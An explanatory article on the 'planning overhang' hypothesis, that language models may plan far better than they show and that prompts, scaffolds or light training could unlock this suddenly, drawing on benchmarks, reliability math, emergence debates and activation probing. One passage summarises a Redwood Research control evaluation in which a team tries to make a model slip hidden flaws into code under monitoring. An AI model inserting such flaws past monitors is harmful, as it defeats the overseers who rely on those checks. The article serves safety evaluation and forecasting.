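# The planning overhang hypothesis: could hidden planning ability in language models be unlocked suddenly?

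## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The planning overhang hypothesis is the claim that large language models can plan much better than their ordinary behaviour shows, and that a better prompt, a better surrounding program or a modest round of training could bring the ability out quickly. The overhang is the gap between the planning a model shows by default and the planning it could show with these changes and no new pretraining. Planning here means choosing a sequence of actions by considering where they lead, before acting or along the way. The idea developed in 2023 and 2024 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. It matters for forecasting because trends in AI capability are based on what models visibly do. If the gap is wide, those trends understate what existing models could be doing a few months later.

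Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows a simple form of this gap. *BANGLAPLAN* (2026) is a set of planning problems in Bangla in which the model must either find a plan that satisfies the constraints or recognise that none exists. When the model had to answer at once, it got 19.5% of plans right, and its rate of wrongly declaring a problem impossible was 41.0%. With its "thinking" mode on, which let it work through each problem in writing first, it got 76.9% of plans right and the rate of wrongly declaring a problem impossible fell to 2.0%. The weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, were identical in both runs. Without thinking mode, the overall score rose from 3.3% for a model in the same family with 2 billion weights to 30.9% for the one with 27 billion. Turning thinking mode on raised the larger model's score to 80.3%.

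This switch is documented and anyone can use it, so it is hardly hidden. The hypothesis is that current models have more such switches that nobody has found yet.

### The basic terms

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of documents. Post-training is everything afterwards: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. The hypothesis rules out new pretraining but allows some post-training, and how much it allows matters a lot.

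A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so it helps to write down partial results that it can use later. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps ahead models can plan without a chain of thought. The test was a puzzle in which several branches of equal length run out from a central point. Given the links and the name of one branch's far end, the model must name the first point on the way there. The links near the centre don't reveal which branch is correct, so the model has to trace the whole branch. With its written reasoning turned off, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat chance on branches of up to five steps, or seven when the prompt included solved examples, and failed on longer ones. This is called latent planning because it happens in the model's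 internal activations and never appears in its output. Models trained to write out the route backwards from the target solved branches of twenty steps, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates.

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. Before these models existed, users had to ask for such reasoning in the prompt. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with the instruction "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by a request to carry out the plan. One problem concerns a dance class of 20 students, of whom 20% take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz and the rest take hip-hop. Given a longer version of the instruction, GPT-3 listed the quantities it needed in order (contemporary dancers,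 students remaining, jazz dancers, hip-hop dancers), calculated them as 4, 16, 4 and 12, and correctly answered that 60% take hip-hop. Average accuracy across six sets of arithmetic problems rose modestly, from 70.4% with the older prompt "Let's think step by step" to 72.9% with the plan-first prompt and 76.7% with the longer version.

Prompts like these are one form of elicitation, which means any method of getting a trained model to show more of what it can do. Other forms include using more computation per answer and light training. Seemingly trivial differences in wording can change the results substantially. Wang and colleagues tested six plan-first prompts on a task that involves tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. GPT-3's accuracy ranged from 70.6% to 99.6%. It scored 96.8% with the plain step-by-step prompt, so the worst planning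 prompt made the model look considerably less able than it was. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under one method and its score under the best method known. For the worst prompt, the gap was 29 points.

A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that supplies tools, memory, prompts and control flow. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a harness that let them read and write files. They told the models to keep separate files for states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers. A textbook search algorithm keeps similar records. Seven of the eight models that could operate the harness were no more accurate overall with it than with an ordinary chain of thought.

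The last term is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Length is measured by the time the task takes a human expert, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that the frontier models of 2022 could reliably do tasks that take an expert about one minute, and that this figure has since grown enormously.

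### Two founding posts

*The Agency Overhang* appeared on LessWrong in spring 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4 and of AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 write prompts for itself in a loop. According to the post, GPT-4 was already superhuman in several respects at tasks people do quickly, but it was bad at making and carrying out long plans, such as running a software company or a research programme on cancer treatments. Scaffolds like AutoGPT split that work into pieces, in which the model writes to memory, reads it back, and judges whether the last step worked. The post infers from this that models have "lots of latent planning ability" that a program could draw out. It says the gap in planning ability might close very suddenly during a training run, or over weeks or months, and considers both dangerous because people might underestimate how quickly a model could acquire the missing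 skills.

If that is right, testing the bare model for safety is not enough, because a model that poses little risk alone might pose a large one inside a powerful scaffold. The post also suggests that models might write better scaffolds for themselves, which would take little computing power. It predicts little effect from this in the short run because models with scaffolds were far worse programmers than people, a judgment based on the models of 2023.

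The post offers no measurements, and "lots" is an impression from watching early scaffolds. In May 2023, *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave a cleaner demonstration with a scaffold for the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 can be combined as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 with a chain of thought solved only 4% of these games. The scaffold made GPT-4 propose several next steps, rate each as sure, maybe or impossible to reach 24, and continue only from the best. GPT-4 then solved 45% of the games when the scaffold kept one candidate at each step, and 74% when it kept five.

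The exact figure is uncertain. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a later run of the same method with GPT-4 that solved 41% of a random sample of 100 games, which is still far above 4%. The harder problem is that some of the planning did not come from GPT-4. People designed the search and the program kept track of it, while GPT-4 supplied suggestions and judgements.

The phrase "planning overhang" comes from a post of 14 July 2024, *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* (Larks, 2024), which makes a different claim. Larks says people used to expect AI to start as weak goal-directed agents and gradually become more capable, so there would have been a period when agents pursued goals but were bad at achieving them. Language models instead learned to plan and forecast rather well while, at least in 2024, having no goals of their own to maximise. Once somebody builds a goal-directed agent, it can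 use these models to plan, so the period of harmless, incompetent agents may never happen.

This argument needs no hidden ability at all. The planning is in plain view, and the missing part is an agent with a use for it. It could hold for a model whose elicitation gap was zero. The practical advice differs too. *The Agency Overhang* calls for a halt to training more powerful models and warns against rushing to build agents. Larks floats nearly the reverse, speeding up work on agents and slowing down the planners, so that agents arrive while the help available to them is still poor. (One commenter under *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* answered that people should prohibit goal-maximising agents and use scaffolded language models instead.)

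The current hypothesis comes from the 2023 post but is narrower. The post counted any way of closing the gap, including further scaling and new architectures. That broader claim is close to "future models will plan better", which hardly anyone disputes. The current version rules out new pretraining, which makes it a claim about models that already exist.

### The hardware analogy

Larks compares the planning overhang to a hardware overhang, an older idea in AI forecasting. A hardware overhang builds up when computing power grows for years while nobody knows how to write the program that would make a machine intelligent. Once somebody writes it, the program can immediately run in many copies or at great speed because the chips already exist, and a longer wait makes the jump bigger. In the planning overhang, abilities learned in pretraining take the place of the chips, and a prompt, scaffold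 or agent takes the place of the missing program.

The comparison conveys the idea of a stock that builds up unused, but it is misleading in two ways. First, people can estimate how many chips exist from sales figures without having the missing program, but nobody can estimate a model's unused planning ability from its weights with similar confidence. The sure way to show that the ability is there is to elicit it, and by then it is no longer unused. Second, chips stay the same when the program arrives, whereas fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can be unclear whether the training released an ability or created it.

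Hardware and planning overhangs also differ in who can reduce them. A hardware overhang grows because nobody has the program that would use the hardware. But users and developers constantly try new prompts and scaffolds on language models, and every method that becomes standard narrows the gap between how well the models can plan and how well they usually do. A planning overhang large enough to worry about must be one that all these attempts have missed.

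### The other meaning of "overhang"

In business and policy writing, "overhang" now usually has a different meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the "capability overhang" as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, companies and countries get from them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, George Osborne (2026), who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, uses the term for the gap between those who take advantage of AI tools and everybody else. He is concerned that some countries will fall behind economically.

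That is a gap in adoption, which access, practice and changed working habits would close without any new discovery about the models. A planning overhang could remain even if every office in the world used the best known agent in the best known way, because the models might still be capable of planning that no one had elicited.

The two kinds of overhang sometimes overlap. *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement*, a newsletter that excerpts a *Wall Street Journal* column, describes how users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming system, found a way to get finished, bug-free programs from it without human intervention. Ethan Mollick, who teaches innovation and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, called this a great example of capability overhang. It is a fair example of both kinds. The users found a better method of elicitation, and this widened the adoption gap because almost everyone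 else kept using the tool in the old way. The subtitle of Mollick's September 2026 post "The Overhang" is about users' own knowledge, taste and agency, which is closer to adoption.

### A definition that depends on the budget

Putting a number on the planning overhang requires a model, a planning test, a default way of running the model and a budget for elicitation. Then:

overhang at budget B = (best score reachable by spending at most B, with no new pretraining) − (default score)

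Invented numbers show how much depends on B. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of planning problems by default.

| Budget | Best method it pays for | Score | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | An afternoon of rewriting prompts | 28% | 8 points |
| $10,000 | A scaffold that searches and checks | 45% | 25 points |
| $1 million | Fine-tuning, plus the scaffold | 70% | 50 points |
| $100 million | A very large round of reinforcement learning | 90% | 70 points |

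Estimates of 8 points and 70 points for this model's overhang can both be right if they assume different budgets. The ability in the bottom row is hard to call hidden, because a developer who spends that much is more or less making a new model. A full budget would also include the running cost, since a method may be cheap to build but too expensive to use on every task.

Real scores depend on the allowance in the same way. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) allows a model up to five answers to each railway puzzle, with a picture of what went wrong after each failure. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% of the main set with its first answer and 59.5% within five. The retries helped other models less. Sol went on to solve 41.7% of the puzzles it had first failed, GPT-6 Astra solved 24.8%, and no other model solved more than 7.7%. Each extra answer added about the same cost but less success. One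 could object that these retries don't belong in an elicitation budget, because the picture gives the model information it lacked the first time.

The size of the overhang can depend as much on the choice of default as on the budget. If Qwen3.5-27B answers at once by default, its overhang on *BANGLAPLAN* is at least 57 points of plan accuracy, but those points no longer count as overhang if the default is to think first. Developers regularly turn the previous year's techniques into standard settings, and the overhang shrinks each time they do.

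No experiment measures the overhang directly, because it depends on the best score reachable by any method, including methods nobody has thought of. Experiments measure the elicitation gap, which is a lower bound on the overhang at the same budget. A failed search for better methods is therefore some evidence against a large overhang, and the strength of that evidence depends on how hard people looked.

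### Four claims

"There is a planning overhang" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one often gets quoted in support of another.

The weakest claim is existence, meaning that some method gets better planning out of a model than its default does, without new pretraining. Flat scores across many methods and tests would count against it, as would gains that come from something other than planning. Individual tests can easily fail to support it. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), chain-of-thought and plan-first prompts helped three of four models, but by margins too small to confirm on 40 tasks. Removing an obvious obstacle also sometimes uncovers very little. TigerLLM, a descendant of Google's Gemma 3 12B, cut that model's rate of badly formatted answers on *BANGLAPLAN* from 70.3% to 19.4%, but the score rose only from 8.5% to 11.1%,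 so the bad formatting had hidden few good answers.

Models may also have hidden ability in some parts of planning but not others. Huang and colleagues found that their models' scores on eight kinds of planning question fell into two groups. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the ability to tell whether an action is possible and what state it leads to, but did little to help models work out which states are reachable at all or what must become true on every route to the goal. Weakness in the second group limits the whole plan, because skill at single steps does not make up for it.

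A natural way to measure the size of an overhang is to ask how much larger a model, or how many months of new releases, it would take to produce the same gain. By that measure the Qwen result is big. Overall scores in the family rose by 7.4 points for each doubling in the number of weights, and thinking added 49.4 points. At the same rate, that gain would take between six and seven doublings, or a model about a hundred times larger. This is a crude extrapolation, and the thinking mode was itself the product of expensive post-training. If old models, even when used as well as possible, seldom came near the default performance of their successors, that would be evidence against a large overhang.

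The gain is cheap if it costs little compared with training the model, and little per task afterwards. It is not cheap if it requires training on the developer's own scale, or searches so long that hiring a person would cost less. Whether it is cheap also depends on who is paying. *The Agency Overhang* discusses the concern that random members of the public might experiment with a model over the internet, so the relevant row of the table is one of the first two.

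Abruptness is the claim that the ability would arrive in a jump. A chart of capability over time would show a level shift, a one-time jump in the trend line that leaves its later slope unchanged. What counts as a jump depends on the timescale. A year's worth of progress in one month is a jump to anyone who plans by the year, and the 2023 post explicitly allowed for weeks or months. It would count against abruptness if elicitation gains came in small pieces, each too small to stand out from the general trend. The overhang could still be large and take few resources to close if people found the methods one at a time. Abruptness also requires that a single method closes most of the gap, or that several arrive together, and that nobody found them earlier.

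## Arguments for and against a sudden gain

Most arguments for a sudden gain start from the fact that one bad step can ruin a long plan. A small improvement in the steps can therefore make a big difference to the plan. Someone who looks only at finished plans might notice little change before a model goes from useless to reliable.

### Compounding reliability

Suppose a model gets each step of a plan right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. It then completes an n-step plan with probability p^n. Solving p^n = 0.5 gives the plan length it completes half the time, n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). For p = 0.99, this is about 69 steps.

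| Chance of getting each step right | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 99% |

When p is close to 1, the achievable plan length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to single-step accuracy but makes the achievable plan ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

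Error rates matter to the planning overhang hypothesis because elicitation might reduce them with little effort. A scaffold that caught and repaired nine out of ten mistakes would move a model from the third row of the table to the fourth, even if the model had learned nothing new about planning.

However, the formula produces a sudden gain only if the error rate falls suddenly. To go from completing a 100-step plan 10% of the time to 90% of the time, a model must cut its error rate per step from about 2.3% to 0.1%, a factor of 22. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found in 2025 that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every seven months. If the error rate halves every seven months, which would produce that trend, the climb from 10% to 90% takes about 31 months. At twice the pace, it still takes well over a year. Compounding can magnify a jump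 that has some other cause, so a sudden gain also requires a method that removes most errors at once using few resources.

### Whether errors are independent

The evidence on independence is mixed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's results on 170 tasks fit a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Under this model, the length an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of its half-life. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks in a row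 and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%. People may be better at repairing mistakes, though averaging over people of different ability could produce the same curve.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the assumption that the failure rate is constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a second parameter, k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is below 1 if the rate falls during a task. He found that k was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If agents do become less likely to fail during a task, long plans are less fragile than p^n implies, and making each step more reliable helps less. Estimates for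 high reliability are very uncertain. Hamilton's curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but they differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that this kind of data can't settle the question. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and most successes on long tasks come from the easier ones, so the failure rate appears to fall even if it is constant within every task. When Zhao simulated this situation, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the typical value for real agents.

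Zhao then tested the steps directly, using chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused the largest part of the difference. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate on the first 48 steps that was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. Errors also became more common later in a run. If Qwen's error rate had been constant, its chance of completing 48 steps would have been the square of its chance of completing the first 24. Its actual chance was on average about 50 percentage points lower than that.

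Part of the explanation may be that models make more errors when their earlier errors are in the context. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, then told them turn by turn which word to look up and add to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. When the researchers edited the history to contain more wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. Larger models had the same weakness, and telling models to check their answers did not fully fix it. Removing old turns from the history helped, and models that reasoned before each answer did not have the problem.

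These results are evidence against the formula but fairly good evidence for the idea of a large gain, because if mistakes cause further mistakes, a method that prevents the early ones also prevents the later ones they would have caused. In a harder version, with many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer immediately. R1, the reasoning model built from it, managed over 100. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. But the experimenters supplied the plan in every case, so the improvement was in the models' ability to carry it out. A user who saw only the final result could easily mistake this for better planning.

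The assumption that models never recover from errors matters just as much. If a model makes errors on 5% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of them, its effective error rate is 0.5%, and its chance of completing 100 steps is 61% instead of 0.6%. A model that previously couldn't repair its errors would get this full gain, but a model that already repairs most of them would improve less, because its scores already include much of the gain.

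### The missing-part argument

Error repair is one example of a more general argument. A model might have every skill it needs to plan well except one, such as memory, error checking or persistence after a setback. Its scores would stay low until it gained the missing skill, which would let it use all the others at once.

Suppose a task requires six independent skills, and a model succeeds at five of them 95% of the time each but at the sixth only 5% of the time. It would complete 4% of tasks, and raising the sixth skill to 95% would increase that to 74%. If the other five skills were at 60%, the same improvement would only raise the completion rate from 0.4% to 7%. The argument for a sudden gain therefore requires that the other skills are already nearly in place, which is hard to check when the overall score is low.

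Some historical evidence is consistent with a sudden gain. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that including examples with written reasoning in the prompt improved the maths of LaMDA, a Google model, only in versions with about 100 billion weights or more. This is what one would expect if the large model lacked only written reasoning, while the smaller ones lacked other necessary parts as well. It also means that an elicitation method that does nothing for this year's model may work on next year's.

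The best reply is that the last missing ability has looked easy to add for years but is not. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical set of predictions about AI progress, makes this argument about the ability to recognise which of one's own ideas are good, and says the problem has felt easy to fix since GPT-3.5, or perhaps GPT-2. Models seem to have nearly everything else, and a person can correct them with a very small hint. But if a person has to give the hint every time, that person is supplying the missing ability.

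Memory is another popular candidate for what models lack, but most of the models Huang and colleagues tested were no more accurate overall with a harness that let them keep files. Those models either did not lack memory or lacked something else as well.

This second possibility makes the argument hard to test. If two of the same six skills are at 5%, the model completes 0.2% of tasks. Repairing one of them raises this to only 4%, which looks like a failure, but repairing the other as well raises it to 74%. A long run of disappointing methods is therefore equally compatible with a jump that is close and with a model that lacks five more parts, and it is hard to tell which from the scores alone.

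Of the arguments here, this one supports a sudden gain most directly, but it is conditional. New parts are also usually crude at first. If the first memory system raised the weak skill from 5% to 30% and a later one raised it to 60%, the score in the first example would go from 4% to 23% to 46%. Those steps are large, but they would be spread over the time it takes people to improve the system.

### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

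A sudden gain in planning is more plausible if other abilities have appeared abruptly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the trend from the small models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion weights, and LaMDA did so until it reached 68 billion. On a test of word meanings, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a similar design and 540 billion weights.

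Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that the scoring created most of these jumps. They explained the jumps by applying the p^n formula to the digits of an answer. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets a five-digit answer entirely right only 3% of the time, while one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. When they counted the wrong digits in GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. With a larger set of problems, they found that even the small models got some answers right. On BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They concede in a footnote that errors on different digits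 are not independent, but the approximation still reproduced the shape of the published curves.

A test result can jump even without compounding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example in which a hidden score rises in proportion to the logarithm of model size, and the test records a pass whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The result goes from 0 to 1 at a single model size, although the hidden score doesn't jump there.

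Wei and colleagues had already raised the scoring explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. Some jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer entirely right. They also found that the models' underlying predictions improved before their scores did, but they could not tell from this when the scores would start to rise.

Later replies criticised the smooth measures themselves. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) points out that a measure can improve while a model learns nothing about the questions. One example is the Brier score, which penalises confidence in wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions with four options and evenly spread right answers, a model that always puts all its confidence on option A scores 1.5 on average, while one that always gives every option 25% gets a much better score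 of 0.75, though neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A smooth curve on such a measure might hide a real jump. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the same researchers concluded that abilities appear when a model's pretraining error falls below a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains even with continuous measures.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also saw jumps on two standard tests even when they measured the probability a model gave to the right answer. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), several continuous measures of language, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together during training. Those models were small, so the result may not hold for large ones. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in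 Large Language Models*, survey the dispute and conclude that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. For instance, models that differ only in the random seed used for training can split into two distinct groups, one with the ability and one without it.

The way tasks are scored explains many of the famous jumps in ability, but probably not all of them. Even the real jumps are weak evidence for a planning overhang, because nearly all of them come from comparing models of different sizes. They suggest that the next round of pretraining could bring a sudden gain, but the hypothesis is about gains without new pretraining.

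The fine-tuning experiments of Snell and colleagues are more relevant. The researchers used school maths problems and exam questions to test versions of an open model, OpenLLaMA, from different points in its pretraining. Some versions did no better than chance when the prompt contained a few examples, but beat chance after fine-tuning on the task. With more fine-tuning data, even weaker versions beat chance. This supports the existence of an overhang, at least if the fine-tuning released an ability instead of teaching it, which is a question for the training experiments. The results also count somewhat against the claim that the gain would be a surprise. From how weak models responded to fine-tuning, the researchers could in some cases predict when models trained with up to four times as much computation would show the ability without fine-tuning.

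All-or-nothing scoring is often the right choice for planning. A travel plan with one impossible connection is useless to the traveller, even if the other nineteen steps are fine. A sudden jump in the score can therefore be a real gain for users even if, for a researcher studying what changed in the model, it is an artefact of the scoring. The practical lesson from Schaeffer and colleagues is to score partial plans as well, since those scores might rise early enough to give a warning.

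### The debate of 2025 and 2026

More recently, people who think there is a substantial overhang have argued that developers replace their models too quickly for anyone to explore what they can do. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what it could do, and users and researchers found out over the following years through better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Developers now put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one. On this view, people will know how to get much more out of today's models in three years, even if nobody can name the method now.

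The main reply is that reinforcement learning already explores much of what models can do. Models attempt a huge number of tasks in training, which reinforces whatever works, so most of the easily reached ability should already appear on similar tasks. One sceptic judged in 2025 that the gap had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The same person suggested a rough upper limit on the remaining gap, based on the assumption that better elicitation could raise models' performance on messier work to the level they reach on the kinds of task they trained on.

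This reply is reasonable for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but weaker for planning a project or running a business, where success is slow to appear and hard to score. People most want models to plan on tasks of this second kind. Developers have put much less training and scaffolding effort into them, and the sceptic accepted that models might well be underperforming there.

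Another possibility is to use far more computation on each answer. When GPT-5 was new, the same sceptic guessed that this could bring capabilities forward by 6 to 12 months, but at a much higher cost. The guess assumes that people would use the computation in roughly the ways they already do. If it is right, the overhang is fairly large but expensive to exploit, and the model that arrives 6 to 12 months later would offer the same ability at an ordinary price.

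Others judge from experience that there is little hidden planning ability left to unlock. To them, models' failures, such as on a difficult bug in unfamiliar code, seem to come from poor understanding, which a better scaffold would not fix. They add that the best prompts are often specific to one task and contain much of the human's own thinking. They propose testing whether the best elicitation anyone can manage would let the best model of 6, 12 or 18 months ago match today's.

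Believers answer that a sceptic's failure to think of a method is poor evidence that none exists. That is a fair point, and recent history supports it. The public had no reasoning models until late 2024, and their success persuaded even some sceptics that earlier models had been well short of what further training could bring out. But the argument gets weaker as more people look for a method and fail to find one.

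Language models are replaced quickly, which is a decent reason to expect that they have some unexplored ability. It is only weak evidence that a gain would be sudden, because exploration usually finds methods one at a time. Rapid replacement also shortens the period in which an undiscovered method matters, since the next model may get the same result by default.

### Whether anyone can set an upper bound

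A bolder argument from the same debate is that nobody can say how capable today's models would be with enough elicitation. One example is the claim that the best current models could automate 95% of today's AI research tasks, given a strong team, four years of work, and a tenth of the computing power used to pretrain them. It is hard to see how anyone could disprove this, though most people would call it false. The direct test would be to spend years on a single model, but no one does this because a better one arrives within months. The tasks people care about also change every couple of years, as in the shift from chatbots to programming agents.

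On this account, researchers last explored language models thoroughly with the BERT family, which dates from 2018. Thousands of people spent years adapting those models to different tasks. Developers may now be leaving good methods of elicitation unused while bigger and better-trained models offer a higher return. Similarly, chip makers turned to putting several processors on one chip only after it became hard to make a single processor faster.

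*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) supports the premise by arguing that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Low scores on hard tests used to provide an informal upper bound, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how models are saturating those tests, including METR's. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, its score can't rule out success on harder tasks.

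Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that does give an upper bound, but the bound covers a different question. In Redwood's example, a team tries as hard as it can to make a model slip hidden flaws into code under monitoring, then conservatively estimates how many flaws the model might insert in one particular deployment. That is much narrower than asking what anyone could achieve with the model in four years.

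A commenter in the discussion of *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?* considers strict guarantees out of reach but probabilistic predictions achievable. A forecaster could estimate a range for a model's abilities and act on the top of that range. Trends across successive models and the gains from past elicitation efforts help to set the range.

Failed searches are also evidence against a sudden gain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a method requiring few resources would hugely improve a model's planning, and that any serious effort has a 10% chance of finding it if it exists. After 30 independent failures, the probability that it exists falls to about 4%. Real efforts are not independent, because people tend to try the same ideas, so the probability would fall less. The failures would still be some evidence against such a method unless the pattern of searching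 were very unusual.

That no one can set an upper bound on the overhang is a good reason to keep some probability on a large one. It is not positive evidence for a large overhang, since the same is true of almost any model at any time. The example also has little bearing on a sudden gain, because a programme that takes a strong team four years and a tenth of the pretraining computation would probably deliver its results in stages. Unless training of new models stopped, later models would overtake the improved model long before the programme finished.

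## Whether models plan internally without writing the plan down

In the most literal kind of planning overhang, a model would compute a good plan in its activations but not use it. Researchers can look for such plans by recording and altering the activations of any model whose weights they have. They have found some planning inside models, mostly a few words ahead in ordinary text and a handful of steps ahead in puzzles.

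Latent planning is different from an overhang, however. If a model plans a rhyme internally and then writes it, the result of the planning is visible in the output. A model with no latent planning could still have a large overhang if it planned well as soon as it was told to write out the steps. Activations matter most to the hypothesis when they contain a plan that the output does not reflect.

### Reading activations and changing them

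A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce each token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, a process called a forward pass. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the text. If a model has a plan it hasn't written down, the plan must be encoded in these activations.

Probing is the easiest way to look for an unwritten plan. Researchers record a model's activations at one position in a text and train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict a word the model writes later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tried this on general text and then on rhyming couplets. In general text, their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guesses based on how common each token is. In the couplets, the last word of the second line came on average eight tokens after the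 line break. A probe at the line break predicted this word far better than the general-text probes predicted tokens at the same distance. This held for the largest Qwen3 (Alibaba), Gemma 3 (Google) and Llama 3 (Meta) models they tested.

A probe's success at predicting a model's later output does not prove that the model planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the counterexample of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no plan. Information can also be present without having any effect. The line break comes right after the rhyming word, and models constantly copy information from one position to another, so a probe might find a trace of the word "fright" there even if no later computation uses it.

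The counterexample applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026), in which two models with 7 and 8 billion weights made 60 random guesses in a row at the heights of British adults. Early in the run, the activations were poor predictors of the number eight tokens later. By the end, they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. Yan and colleagues conclude that a model plans poorly from a human's prompt and better once it is continuing its own text. If so, human prompts would be holding back the model's planning, which would be a kind of overhang. But the models always wrote their single most likely token, which can lead to a repeating pattern. Later numbers would then be predictable for the same reason as 0, 2, 4, 6. The researchers did not change the activations, so the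 experiment cannot distinguish planning from repetition.

Causal interventions can show whether a model's activations influence what it writes later. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy the activations at one position from the second run into the first. Ma and Rui used a first line ending in "a sudden sense of fright" and another ending in "fear". With activations from the second line copied into the first, the model finished the couplet with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear" even though that word was not in its prompt, so the copied activations must have influenced the rhyme. Researchers can also add numbers to the activations to steer the model towards a word or sound, or delete part of the activations and see what the model can no longer do.

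Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, requires that something in the activations cause the model to write a particular word later. The second, backward planning, requires that it also cause the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word. They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" anyway, so the representation did not affect the choice of the word leading up to "Austin". The second condition makes this planning in the ordinary sense of choosing actions by where they lead.

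### Rhyming couplets

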